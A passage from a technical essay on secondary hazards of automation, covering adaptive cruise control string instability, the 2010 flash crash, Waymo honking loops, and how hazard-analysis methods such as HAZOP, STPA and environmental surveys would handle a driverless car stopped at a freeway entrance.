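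They then put seven identical sedans behind a lead car at 50 mph, with ACC on the shortest setting. The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each follower braked more sharply than the one ahead of it, and the last had lost 25 mph when its ACC switched off and left the driver in control. (Korbmacher and colleagues give 19 mph, which is the difference between the first and last cars' drops.) The drop grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car, so the gain of 1.2 in the example is realistic. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph for the last car, which suggests that the models understate the problem.

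In the model, the car's acceleration is k₁ times the error in its gap plus k₂ times the difference in speed between it and the car ahead. If we ignore sensor delay, Korbmacher and colleagues' general condition for string stability reduces to k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2, where T is the time gap in seconds. For the sedan on its shortest setting, k₁ is 0.052, k₂ is 0.338 and T is 0.82, so the left side is 0.59. The highest value for any of the 14 combinations of car and setting is 0.9, well below the required 2.

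A longer gap or a stronger response to differences in speed raises the left side of the condition. On its longest setting, the sedan would have to respond nearly three times as strongly to meet the condition, and the sensor delay raises the requirement further. Passengers would feel the stronger response as jerkier driving. Korbmacher and colleagues say manufacturers have put comfort and smoothness first.

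With the delay included, the sedan's calculated gain at the shortest setting is about 1.28 for a swing that repeats every 35 seconds but only about 0.3 for one that repeats every six seconds, so the car amplifies slow changes and smooths out quick ones. This may be why *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), which reported an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, found that an unstable system could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

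The line test used only one model, at its shortest gap setting. Ordinary traffic is more mixed, but other tests that Korbmacher and colleagues review also showed instability. Makridis and colleagues (2020) tested five ACC cars from four manufacturers in Sweden and saw clear signs of instability, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Ciuffo and colleagues (2021) got the same result with ten cars at a proving ground in Hungary. In a database of several such experiments, however, longer gaps promoted string stability, whereas Gunter's cars were unstable even at their longest gap setting.

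The evidence on response times is less settled. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) cites field experiments in which adaptive cruise control (ACC) responded about as fast as human drivers, and others in which it made speeds less variable under some conditions.

Automated following can be stable. In *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) set the controllers of six automated cars themselves, using a gap of 1.5 seconds. In a line of seven vehicles, speed oscillations grew only slightly. When the researchers added human drivers to make a line of ten, the automated cars still reduced the oscillations considerably, but they made no significant difference in lines of 13 and 20. In Stern and colleagues' (2018) experiment, a single controlled car among 21 on a circular track smoothed the traffic.

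But a steadier line of cars can carry less traffic. In Zheng's experiment, more vehicles per hour got through as the share of automated cars fell. People are also more likely to cut into longer gaps, as drivers already do in front of Waymo's cars. Radio links between cars reduce this trade-off by signalling that a car ahead is braking before the following car's sensors could measure it. Milanés and Shladover (2014) found that four production-style ACC cars were stable only with such links, but Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that the links will become common soon.

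### From congestion to collision

A growing slowdown is mostly a nuisance as long as the braking stays gentle. If a car's speed swings by 11 m/s (25 mph) over a 35-second cycle, its hardest braking is only about 1 m/s². The same swing over ten seconds requires braking of about 3.5 m/s². The sedan in Gunter's test amplifies slow swings, so a line of such cars would normally produce stop-and-go traffic, as human drivers also do. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive evenly round a circular track, and small variations in their driving grew into a traffic jam without any obstacle.

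The follower risks a collision if the gap closes before it has slowed enough. Suppose a car copies the speed of the car ahead two seconds late. If the car ahead slows by 2 m/s and stays at the lower speed, the gap shrinks by 4 m. If it slows by 11 m/s, the gap shrinks by 22 m. At 50 mph on its shortest setting, the sedan keeps a gap of about 26 m, so the larger drop would leave 4 m. If the sedan responded after 2.5 seconds, the slowest response in the Swedish tests, it would hit the car ahead unless it or its driver braked harder.

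The driver may have to take over at a bad moment. The sedan's ACC stops working below 25 mph, so the last driver in the test got control back near the lowest speed of the deepest slowdown. Drivers who had been paying attention would probably manage, since they need only press the brake. Someone driving without ACC may also be following the last ACC car, and would face the deepest slowdown in the line without knowing that it began as a 6 mph drop in speed several cars ahead.

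Some of the longer lines of cars that Gunter and colleagues simulated ended in collisions, but they caution that their simulation left out the emergency braking that real cars have. Knoop and colleagues (2019) drove seven cars with adaptive cruise control in a line for almost 500 km on public roads. Lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that the researchers saw a risk of collision when speeds oscillated. Neither study shows how often such crashes happen.

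Long lines of ACC cars should become more common as more drivers use ACC. If one car in five uses it and the cars mix at random, the chance that any given five cars in a row all use it is 0.03%. If half of them use it, the chance is 3%.

String stability alone does not prevent collisions, as *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) warns. A car that starts too close to the one ahead may hit it even while the oscillations are shrinking. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter condition, overdamped string stability, in which each disturbance dies away without oscillation. This rules out collisions while one car follows another, at least mathematically.

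### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs react to one another through prices and volumes, much as ACC cars do through speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US share index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, and then recovered. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

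The market was already volatile, with fewer buyers than usual. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a selling program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Their programs avoid holding many contracts, so they soon began to sell too, often to one another. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. As *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains, the higher volume then made the original program sell faster.

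This loop also has a gain. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to five contracts of trading within a minute. The program responds by selling another 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 contracts. The loop then settles, but the program ends up selling 1.8 times as fast as it would if its own sales added nothing to the volume. If each sale led to more than about 11 contracts of trading, every round of selling would be larger than the last.

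Other programs withdrew from the market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by 2:45:28 p.m., waiting orders to buy shares in a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. A program that stops buying when prices move strangely protects its owner but leaves fewer buyers for everyone else, so the next sale pushes the price down further. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as clearly erroneous.

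At that same second, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the report's finding that selling pressure eased during the pause, buying interest rose, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though buyers attracted by low prices might soon have reversed the fall anyway.

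The pause stopped sellers and buyers together, so it worked where the separate withdrawals had done damage. Roads have no equivalent, because a control centre that stopped every car for five seconds would create the hazard it was trying to prevent, as the blackout in San Francisco showed on a smaller scale.

### How much did one order cause?

By the report's own figures, the fund's order played a large role. Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., investors who were not simply trading in and out sold more than 80,000 E-Minis net, and others of the same kind bought about 50,000. The fund's program made about 35,000 of those sales. Without it, sales and purchases would have been roughly equal, although some of the buyers probably bought only because the price had dropped.

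However, the program kept selling after the pause, until 2.51 p.m. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program completed the whole order within 20 minutes, which means that it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes. Prices rose even though it was selling more than twice as fast as before. The order seems to have been dangerous only while buyers were scarce and fast traders were amplifying its effect.

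*The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on detailed trading records, cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. The presentation concludes, however, that high-frequency traders did not cause it, because they traded that day as they had on the three days before. Their usual trading could still have made the crash worse, because a rule that is harmless in a calm market can deepen a fall in a thin one.

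A later criminal case complicates the report's account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, over E-Mini orders that he placed intending to cancel them, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. How much his orders contributed to the crash is also disputed.

Regulators could reduce the risk without deciding how to divide the blame, because a trading halt interrupts a fall regardless of who started it. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the SEC had already approved a rule in June that halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

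### Speed, uniformity and nobody to notice

Few people could have read a screen, decided and placed an order during the five-second pause, but five seconds is a long time for trading programs, so other programs probably did much of the early buying. By comparison, the crew of Air France 447 needed 11 seconds just to recognise that they had lost their speed readings. A human supervisor could not have stopped the fall as quickly as the exchange's automatic safeguard did.

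A human driver can see brake lights three cars ahead and ease off early. Korbmacher and colleagues note that current ACC systems lack this kind of anticipation. ACC also responds no faster than most drivers, and possibly more slowly.

Identical machines also repeat the same error. Five cars with a gain of 1.2 turn a 2 m/s dip into one of 5 m/s. If one of the five has a gain of 0.6, the dip ends at about 2.5 m/s. Human drivers vary, so a line of them will often include someone who leaves a long gap and absorbs the wave. Cars with the same software lack that variation. They can also get stuck facing each other, as Waymo cars did in San Francisco. Ahmed Banafa, an AI expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, said that people settle such moments with eye contact and body language, but automated vehicles follow rigid rules and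 may all hesitate.

Waymo cars also produced a loop of this kind that put nobody in danger. In the summer of 2024 the company began parking robotaxis between rides in a San Francisco car park next to a block of flats. The cars were programmed to honk when another vehicle came too close, as Kothari (2024) reports in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other*. When the car park was crowded, a car pulling into a space held up others, which bunched together and honked, sometimes at four in the morning. A horn is useful when a driver can hear it and stop, but these cars had no drivers, so only the neighbours heard the honking.

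Randol White told the Los Angeles Times that he at first found the driverless Waymo taxis' honking funny (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). Human drivers would have stopped within minutes because the honking was plainly pointless. The software had no way to measure whether honking was pointless, and each honk was correct under its rules. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two software updates.

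The fund's selling program had the same limitation, since its instructions ignored price. A human trader might have made the same mistake, but could have asked why the market was collapsing. But having people present isn't enough if they see only their own part of the situation. Every car in Gunter's line had a driver, and to each driver a slowdown looked like an ordinary response to the car ahead.

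Someone or something has to monitor the whole group of machines. The exchange could do this because every E-Mini order passed through it. Waymo could have done it too, with an alert for when a parked fleet honked more than, say, 20 times in an hour. No one can monitor a whole line of ACC cars from different manufacturers this way, so engineers have to look for the instability beforehand by testing or simulating many cars together. A test of only two cars would show a 6 mph drop in speed growing to about 7 mph, which few people would think worth reporting.

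## Finding these chains in a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis can miss a secondary hazard if it leaves out the people and machines that react to the system, just as a test with two cars misses a slowdown that grows along a line of ten. Most established methods of searching for hazards start with what the machine might do wrong, so they find direct hazards more readily than secondary ones.

Applying each method to the US 101 crash shows how much of the chain it finds. In that crash, a Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane just past the stop sign on an on-ramp, and an SUV going round it hit a pickup in the next lane. An analyst working before the crash would have had only the stationary car to start from. A useful method should lead the analyst from that car to the driver coming off the ramp, and then to the pickup.

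### HAZOP

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) began in chemical plants. Engineers combined each flow of material with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to think of ways it could go wrong. "Less" cooling water, for example, could let a tank overheat. For vehicles, analysts usually apply the guidewords to functions such as detecting an object or braking.

Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat set out the steps of a HAZOP in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*. Analysts describe the system in full and break it into parts. They apply every guideword to every part and discard the combinations that make no sense. For each remaining deviation, they record the causes, the consequences and a recommendation.

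Hawkins's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, York's guidance for the car industry, describes a version for automated driving with separate guidewords for three kinds of activity.

| Activity | Guidewords |
|---|---|
| Perception | no, non-existent, erroneous, too large, too small |
| Planning | not relevant, relevant object not (chosen), conflicting, physically not possible |
| Action | absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small |

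Several of these lead to the freeway stop. "Erroneous" perception could make the car believe it is on a different road. "Conflicting" planning could route it onto a road it isn't allowed to use. "Absent" action, applied to accelerating, leaves the car stationary when it should be joining traffic. The analyst then combines each deviation with a scene, such as a freeway entrance in the rain, and writes down what could happen. The obvious entry is that a vehicle hits the stationary car from behind. That entry completes the worksheet, and nothing in the guidewords prompts the analyst to consider a driver who avoids the car.

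An analysis of a very similar stop shows how easily this happens. Manufacturers normally keep such work confidential, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues published theirs in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017). Their vehicle protects roadworks on the hard shoulders of German motorways. It follows a work vehicle at no more than 12 km/h, with nobody on board, and sometimes has to pass the lanes where traffic joins and leaves.

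Two entries in the analysis cover an unintended stop in one of those lanes, which leads vehicles entering or leaving the motorway to collide with the protective vehicle. The team judged this controllable because drivers who are leaving are already braking or ready to, and drivers who are joining are generally travelling at a moderate speed. Neither entry mentions a driver who pulls out round the vehicle into the motorway traffic, which is dangerous at the same moderate speed that makes it easy to stop.

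Stolte and his co-authors did consider drivers' reactions in several other entries, where the protective vehicle drifts into a lane carrying a convoy of trucks. The first truck swerves to avoid it, and the second, whose driver could not see past the first, touches it. But nothing in the procedure required them to trace reactions to the stop in the same way. They relied on contributors with between one and more than ten years of experience, and they warn that using expert knowledge alone might lead to missed scenarios.

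The remedy is to ask, for each entry, who will react to the vehicle's behaviour and how. In the case of the stationary car, a driver coming off the ramp steers left. Asking the same question about that driver leads to the pickup.

### What someone outside can see

An extra question adds work to a list that may already be too long. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to analyse the same roadworks vehicle systematically. It started with 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering cut these to 750, which people then had to assess.

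Graubohm and his co-authors propose listing only what the vehicle visibly does, regardless of what has failed inside it. A vehicle can fail to accelerate, brake or change course when it should, or do one of these things when it shouldn't. Each of the 37 malfunctions fits one of these six deviations. Combining the six deviations with 108 scenes gives 648 scenarios before any filtering.

This approach suits secondary hazards because other people also react to what they can see. A driver coming off the ramp meets the same stationary car whether a sensor has failed or the software lacks permission. The six deviations also cover behaviour that no single malfunction would cause. However, engineers later have to work out which functions could produce each deviation, whereas conventional HAZOP records that link during the analysis.

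An outside view still depends on which road users the scene includes. In the worked example, an automated car slows to pass a pedestrian who has stopped at the centre line. For sudden braking, Graubohm and colleagues list a hazard to the car's own passengers. The scene has no vehicle behind the car that could run into it. The pedestrian might take the braking as an invitation to cross, but the list of hazards to the pedestrian covers only the car driving into them. Adding a following vehicle to every scene, and vehicles in any adjacent lanes, would make such omissions less likely.

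### SACE decision tables

SACE, the York method, starts from the choices an autonomous system makes. The analyst breaks a task into steps and marks the points where the system has to find the answer to a yes-or-no question and the points where it has to choose. For each choice, the analyst lists the options and combines them with what is really there and what the system believes is there.

Hawkins and colleagues give a table for a robot that may meet an object on its path. These are some of its entries, with the wording simplified.

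| Object is there | Robot believes it is there | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction hazard |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction hazard |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

"Stop and wait" has the same outcome whether or not the robot has noticed the object. The guidance's final description of a hazardous scenario covers the task, the surroundings and the decision. It leaves out beliefs because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause of a bad decision. The list can therefore include correct stops as well as mistaken ones, such as the car's unneeded stop at a roundabout.

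The phrase "possible obstruction hazard" leaves out who is obstructed and what they might do next. The word "safe" also needs checking, because when the robot changes path to avoid an object, it may make someone nearby step backwards.

The next table applies the same scheme to the freeway. The car has to decide what to do when it may not have permission to use the road. The last three columns are illustrative and do not come from the York guidance.

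| Road is off limits | Car believes it is | Option | Outcome | Reacting party | Likely reaction | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop in the lane | Possible obstruction | Driver coming off the ramp | Steers left before reaching the speed of traffic | Collision with a vehicle in the next lane |
| Yes | Yes | Stop in the lane | Possible obstruction | Driver in the next lane | Brakes hard for a slow car pulling out | Rear-end collision in the next lane |
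| Yes | Yes | Stop in the lane | Possible obstruction | The car's passenger | Gets out | Person on foot beside fast traffic |
| No | Yes | Stop in the lane | Possible obstruction | The same three people | The same | The same |
| Yes | Yes | Stay at the stop sign | Blocked ramp | Drivers queuing behind | Reverse or squeeze past | Low-speed collision on the ramp |
| Yes | Yes | Drive to the next exit | Car uses a road it has no permission for | Probably nobody | Nothing unusual | No secondary hazard |

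Correcting the car's belief would help only in the fourth row, where the road was open to it. In the first three rows, the belief is right and the decision creates the danger. Better detection would therefore leave most of the problem in place, while a different rule about where to stop would deal with it. A designer can also use the table to compare the options. Driving to the next exit looks best if the car can drive normally on a freeway.

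Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, present a very similar table and tell analysts to include only the surroundings relevant to the decision. In their example, a shuttle is about to enter a roundabout, and they leave out a pedestrian on the footpath 20 m behind it because that person will not influence the shuttle's decision. An analyst could leave out a pickup in the next lane for the same reason, since it has no bearing on whether a car should stop in its own lane. For secondary hazards, the analyst also has to include anyone the decision might influence.

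Osborne and his co-authors have a good reason for the restriction. They criticise a form of HAZOP used on robots as exhaustive but unfocused, because the number of combinations grows quickly without necessarily revealing the most serious problems. They use the decision table to choose where a detailed HAZOP is worth the effort. They also list a shuttle that stops with no cyclist present, and note that someone could run into the back of it if it brakes sharply. So they considered a driver behind, even though that driver's presence might not have changed the shuttle's decision.

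York's guidance tells analysts to check the finished list, for instance by asking an independent expert to review it or by simulating the scenarios. A simulation would reveal the freeway chain only if the simulated drivers can make mistakes. If every driver waits for a large gap before moving left, the stop will look safe however many times the analysts run the simulation.

### STPA: the other driver as a controller

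System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be software or a person, gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because its model of what it is controlling is wrong. This may happen even when every component is working as designed. In York's cross-domain guidance, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat divide the method into four steps.

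1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back.
3. They check each command for four faults: a missing command, a command that is itself dangerous, bad timing, and a wrong duration.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The controllers in the diagram are usually parts of the machine and its own operator. For example, Hawkins reproduces a diagram for adaptive cruise control that includes the driver. For a driverless car, an analyst who draws only these controllers could leave every human on the road out of the diagram.

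An analyst can avoid this problem by drawing the SUV's driver as a controller. The driver controls the SUV by steering, braking and accelerating, and gets information through the windows and mirrors. The driver also has a mental model of what the car ahead is doing and whether the next lane is free. The driverless car gives the driver no commands, but its movements and lights help shape this model.

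The four checks then produce a list of unsafe actions by the driver.

| Check | Unsafe action by the driver coming off the ramp |
|---|---|
| Missing | Neither brakes nor steers, and hits the stopped car |
| Dangerous in itself | Steers left while a vehicle is alongside |
| Bad timing | Steers left before reaching the speed of traffic |
| Wrong duration | Stops accelerating halfway through the lane change |

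The analyst traces the second action back by asking what the driver must have believed. The driver probably thought the next lane was free. The driver could have got this wrong by checking the lane, looking forward, noticing that the car ahead wasn't moving, and steering without checking again. The driver may have expected the car ahead to be pulling away, perhaps because its hazard lights weren't on.

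That explanation suggests several requirements for the driverless car. It should not leave the stop sign until it knows it may use the road beyond. If it has to stop, it should switch on its hazard lights before it slows down. It should also stop where approaching drivers can see it before they start looking for a gap. HAZOP and the decision table can show that a driver might steer left, but they are less help in explaining why.

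The drawback is that the analysis takes a lot of work and judgement. Hawkins cites an STPA of a lane-centring system that identified more than 1,000 causal factors. He describes the last step as the hardest, because it relies heavily on the analysts' knowledge and has no systematic procedure. Including people outside the system makes that step harder. An engineer can look up how the car's software modelled the situation, but has to guess what the SUV's driver believed, and the diagram only shows where a guess is needed.

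### People's state of mind

A mental model leaves out how a person feels, which can also affect what they do. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the four steps of STPA to find vehicle behaviour that could harm an occupant psychologically. It describes the occupant's state by four components: trust, a sense of control, predictability (which includes surprise and shock) and a sense of support. Analysts consider that state, the vehicle's condition and events outside the vehicle when judging whether an action is unsafe.

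This version of STPA draws attention to the passenger in the freeway stop. Saying nothing after a stop might be acceptable on a quiet street, but it could be an unsafe action when traffic is passing at 70 km/h and the passenger has no idea how long the stop will last. The analysis is about the distress itself, so to find a secondary hazard, the analyst has to go one step further and consider what happens if the frightened passenger opens the door.

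The framework would be hard to extend to the SUV's driver because it relies on questionnaires and on measurements such as heart rate and eye movements, which researchers can collect from volunteers but not from strangers passing a stopped car. Sirgabsou and his co-authors have also demonstrated it on only one scenario, so there is little evidence yet of how much it adds to an ordinary STPA.

### Several machines at once

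Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock from one crusher to another. People drive a loader and an excavator among the haulers. A central fleet-control system assigns the haulers their tasks, but an operator can take over a single hauler by remote control. The operator sends a takeover request, and fleet control accepts it and sends the hauler a command to follow the remote control.

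The team checked each of these messages. If a request goes out by accident, a hauler could leave fleet control without the operator knowing, and then move towards people. If fleet control tells a hauler to switch over when nobody has asked, the hauler could be moving with nothing controlling it. A first brainstorming session on this simplified case identified 15 unsafe commands.

They classed a delayed request as harmless because at worst it would frustrate the operator. That judgement may be too quick for someone looking for secondary hazards. An operator tired of waiting might walk over to see what is wrong, and be standing beside the hauler when the delayed request finally goes through.

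Baumgart and Punnekkat's main criticism is that STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss combinations of commands and failures that spread from machine to machine. They propose three further checks for groups of machines, each with a counterpart on the freeway.

The first check is whether all the machines have the same information about the situation. A driverless car might be waiting for help while the remote operator's screen still lists it as driving. Another check is for deadlock, where everyone follows the rules and nobody can move. The driverless car could be waiting for the traffic behind it to clear while the driver behind waits for it to go. The last check is whether a safe state is reachable. If a car has stopped on a freeway and may never drive on one without permission, it has no permitted way to get off.

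The researchers made these checks with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to another under fixed rules. A computer can search the diagram for combinations of states that nobody intended. This works well for haulers, whose rules are in their software. For a human driver, the analyst has to write down the possible moves, and the search will miss any combination that depends on a move the analyst left out.

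Ul Muram and her co-authors applied HAZOP to a similar quarry by combining guidewords with the messages between machines. If a loader's position arrives "late", a hauler may fail to keep a safe distance from it. They then used fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Their approach records how one machine's error affects another, which an analysis of a single vehicle can miss.

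An analyst could treat everything that freeway drivers can see a driverless car do as if it were a message to them. "Late" could then mean hazard lights that come on after the SUV has left the stop sign, "incorrect" could mean a flashing indicator on a car that is not about to move, and "more" could mean a fleet whose hazard lights flash at every short pause, until drivers stop paying attention to them.

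### Starting from everything outside the robot

Engineers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed a different method after conventional guidewords had worked poorly for them. Between April and June 2011, they held six sessions to analyse a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch a drink and deliver it. They used guidewords for services that are missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.

Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, report that these guidewords were good at finding internal errors, such as a gripper that fails to hold a cup firmly enough. But the team couldn't judge how serious an error was without knowing what was near the robot, since a robot that crosses a room too fast might hit a chair or a child. Using the guidewords, the team identified only the outside objects the robot needed for its job, and nobody was prompted to consider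 a child. The researchers warn that a set of guidewords can look so complete that manufacturers believe they have found every hazard.

The researchers divided the robot's interactions into two groups. Mission interactions are part of its job, such as taking an order from a customer. Non-mission interactions are all others, such as those with a child running between the tables or with a wet floor. They suggest that non-mission interactions may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to handle. Interactions with most reacting parties on a pavement or a freeway belong in this second group.

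Their method, environmental survey hazard analysis, therefore begins outside the robot. The analysts go through three broad categories.

- Features of the environment include the type of area, the surface, fixed features and conditions such as temperature.
- Obstacles and simple objects have no purpose of their own. The analysts sort them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and solid volumes, and sort the solid ones by whether they can move.
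- Agents move with a purpose. They include automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

The categories are meant to cover every possible object, so that analysts can show they have considered every category, but analysts still have to think of the examples themselves.

On the freeway, the survey lists the missing shoulder and the drop beside the bridge as fixed features, rain as a condition, and the barrier as an obstacle. The agents include the driver coming off the ramp, the driver of a pickup in the next lane, the passenger, and later a breakdown crew. The list is useful because an analyst using HAZOP could finish the worksheet without writing down either the pickup or the drop.

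To find a chain, the analyst still has to look at how the people on the list could affect one another. The worksheet records how the robot interacts with one object at a time, but the pickup collides with the SUV and never interacts with the driverless car. Five people make ten pairs and ten people make 45, but the analyst can quickly drop most of them by asking whether the stopped car would bring the two people closer together.

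The first trial with people outside the research team took place at a workshop in September 2011, where a group of four spent less than two hours applying the survey to the robot waiter. They found many possible hazards and suggested many safety requirements, and the researchers concluded that the analysis had been effective. The group's worksheet includes the robot slipping on spilled water and falling at a doorstep, either of which could injure someone. These are direct hazards, so the trial is weak evidence that the survey finds secondary ones.

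The participants also needed help from the researchers, asked for better guidance, and ignored a worksheet column they would have found hard to fill in. No second group tried another method on the same task for the same length of time, so the result shows that newcomers can find hazards with the survey, but not that they find more than they would without it.

In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) acknowledge that the method's categories rest on an informal idea of how objects appear to a robot's sensors, and that nobody has proved they cover everything. The number of combinations may also make the survey impractical for complex systems. Harper and Caleb-Solly hope a more formal classification will solve both problems. People at later workshops generally liked the method, but most were robotics researchers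 and students, not practising safety engineers.

*A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions* (Bolbot, 2022) gives some independent support for starting outside the machine. It ranks the objects an autonomous ship may meet by how often the ship meets them and how bad a collision could be. The method identified objects that did not appear in data from the Automatic Identification System, the transponders that ships use to broadcast their positions. Encounters with small ships ranked as the most critical. The ranking could also help shorten a long survey, but it considers collisions with the ship itself, so a small boat that swerves away from the ship and hits another boat would need a separate entry.

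### Choosing and combining the methods

| Method | Starting point | What it finds in the freeway stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | The car's functions | A stationary car and a collision from behind | A driver who steers round the car |
| SACE decision table | The car's choices | An obstruction, and a better option | People who have no influence on the choice |
| STPA with other drivers added | Who controls what | Why a driver might move left too soon | Combinations of actions |
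| Environmental survey | Everything near the car | The pickup, the rain and the drop | How people affect one another |

There is little direct evidence on which method works best. The lane-centring system that Hawkins discusses is a rare case where analysts applied two of the methods to the same design. HAZOP combined seven guidewords with 24 functions and produced 113 hazardous malfunctions, while STPA produced its 1,000 or more causal factors. The larger number doesn't show that STPA found more hazards, because each malfunction can have several causes, and an average of about nine would explain the gap.

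Lynas and Haight compare methods more directly in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. They assessed four methods on automated haulage, automated longwall mining and remotely controlled processing plants to find out which was most effective and which users would accept. Only one of the four, STPA, also appears in the table above. The method that works best in a mine might work less well on a freeway, because a mining company can consult and train the people who work around its machines, but nobody can ask each driver entering a freeway what they expect.

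Adding reactions quickly increases the work in every method. If a team has 648 scenarios, as in Graubohm's approach, and considers two reactions from each of three parties, it has 3,888 entries to assess, which would take 324 hours at five minutes each. The team could start with the entries it would otherwise close as harmless, controllable or a mere obstruction. These would include the chain from the freeway stop, since Stolte's team rated a similar stop as controllable.

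All of the methods require imagination, but they differ in what the analyst has to imagine. A HAZOP team has to think of other people unprompted, whereas an environmental survey includes a prompt for people in general, and STPA includes four prompts for what each person might do wrong. It therefore makes sense to start with the survey to list who is nearby, then use a decision table to find choices that affect them, and save STPA for the two or three people whose reactions matter most.

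Completeness is the hardest quality to demonstrate, but two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 secondary hazards, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found about half of all the hazards, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to think of, which is likely when both teams consist of engineers who have read the same accident reports.

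The law may require less than a complete hazard analysis. Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that under British law, a developer has to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and can defend itself by showing that a harm was not foreseeable. That defence fails if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified the hazard. Each published crash makes the defence harder, and a developer could hardly claim now that a swerve round a car stopped at a freeway entrance was unforeseeable.

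Researchers could also use published crashes to test the methods more fairly than by counting entries. They could give several teams a vehicle's design and a map of the roads it uses, but not its crash history, and assign each team a different method and the same number of hours. Independent judges would then check which teams had found the chains that later happened. The teams would need people who had not heard of the crashes, and the judges would have to count false alarms, because a team that lists every conceivable reaction will include the right one.

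## Estimating how people will react and how bad it would be

Once engineers have listed the chains, they still have to decide which ones to deal with first. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) describes the usual next step as predicting how often each hazard will occur and how severe its consequences will be, then combining the two into a risk. For a secondary hazard, engineers have to include in that prediction what the driver behind, the pedestrian or the pilot will do.

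### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in cars, analysts give each hazardous situation three ratings.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. C0 means that the people involved can generally avoid the harm by reacting in time. C1 means that at least 99% of them could, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

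The sum of the three numbers sets a safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must guard against the fault. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, means ordinary quality management is enough.

Stolte and colleagues rated several kinds of unintended braking for their roadworks vehicle, which a person drives to the site at up to 90 km/h before it begins its slow automated work.

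| Unintended braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking in a convoy at up to 90 km/h | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Braking at 4 m/s² in the same convoy | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Full braking from very low speed | S0 | E0 | C0 | None needed |

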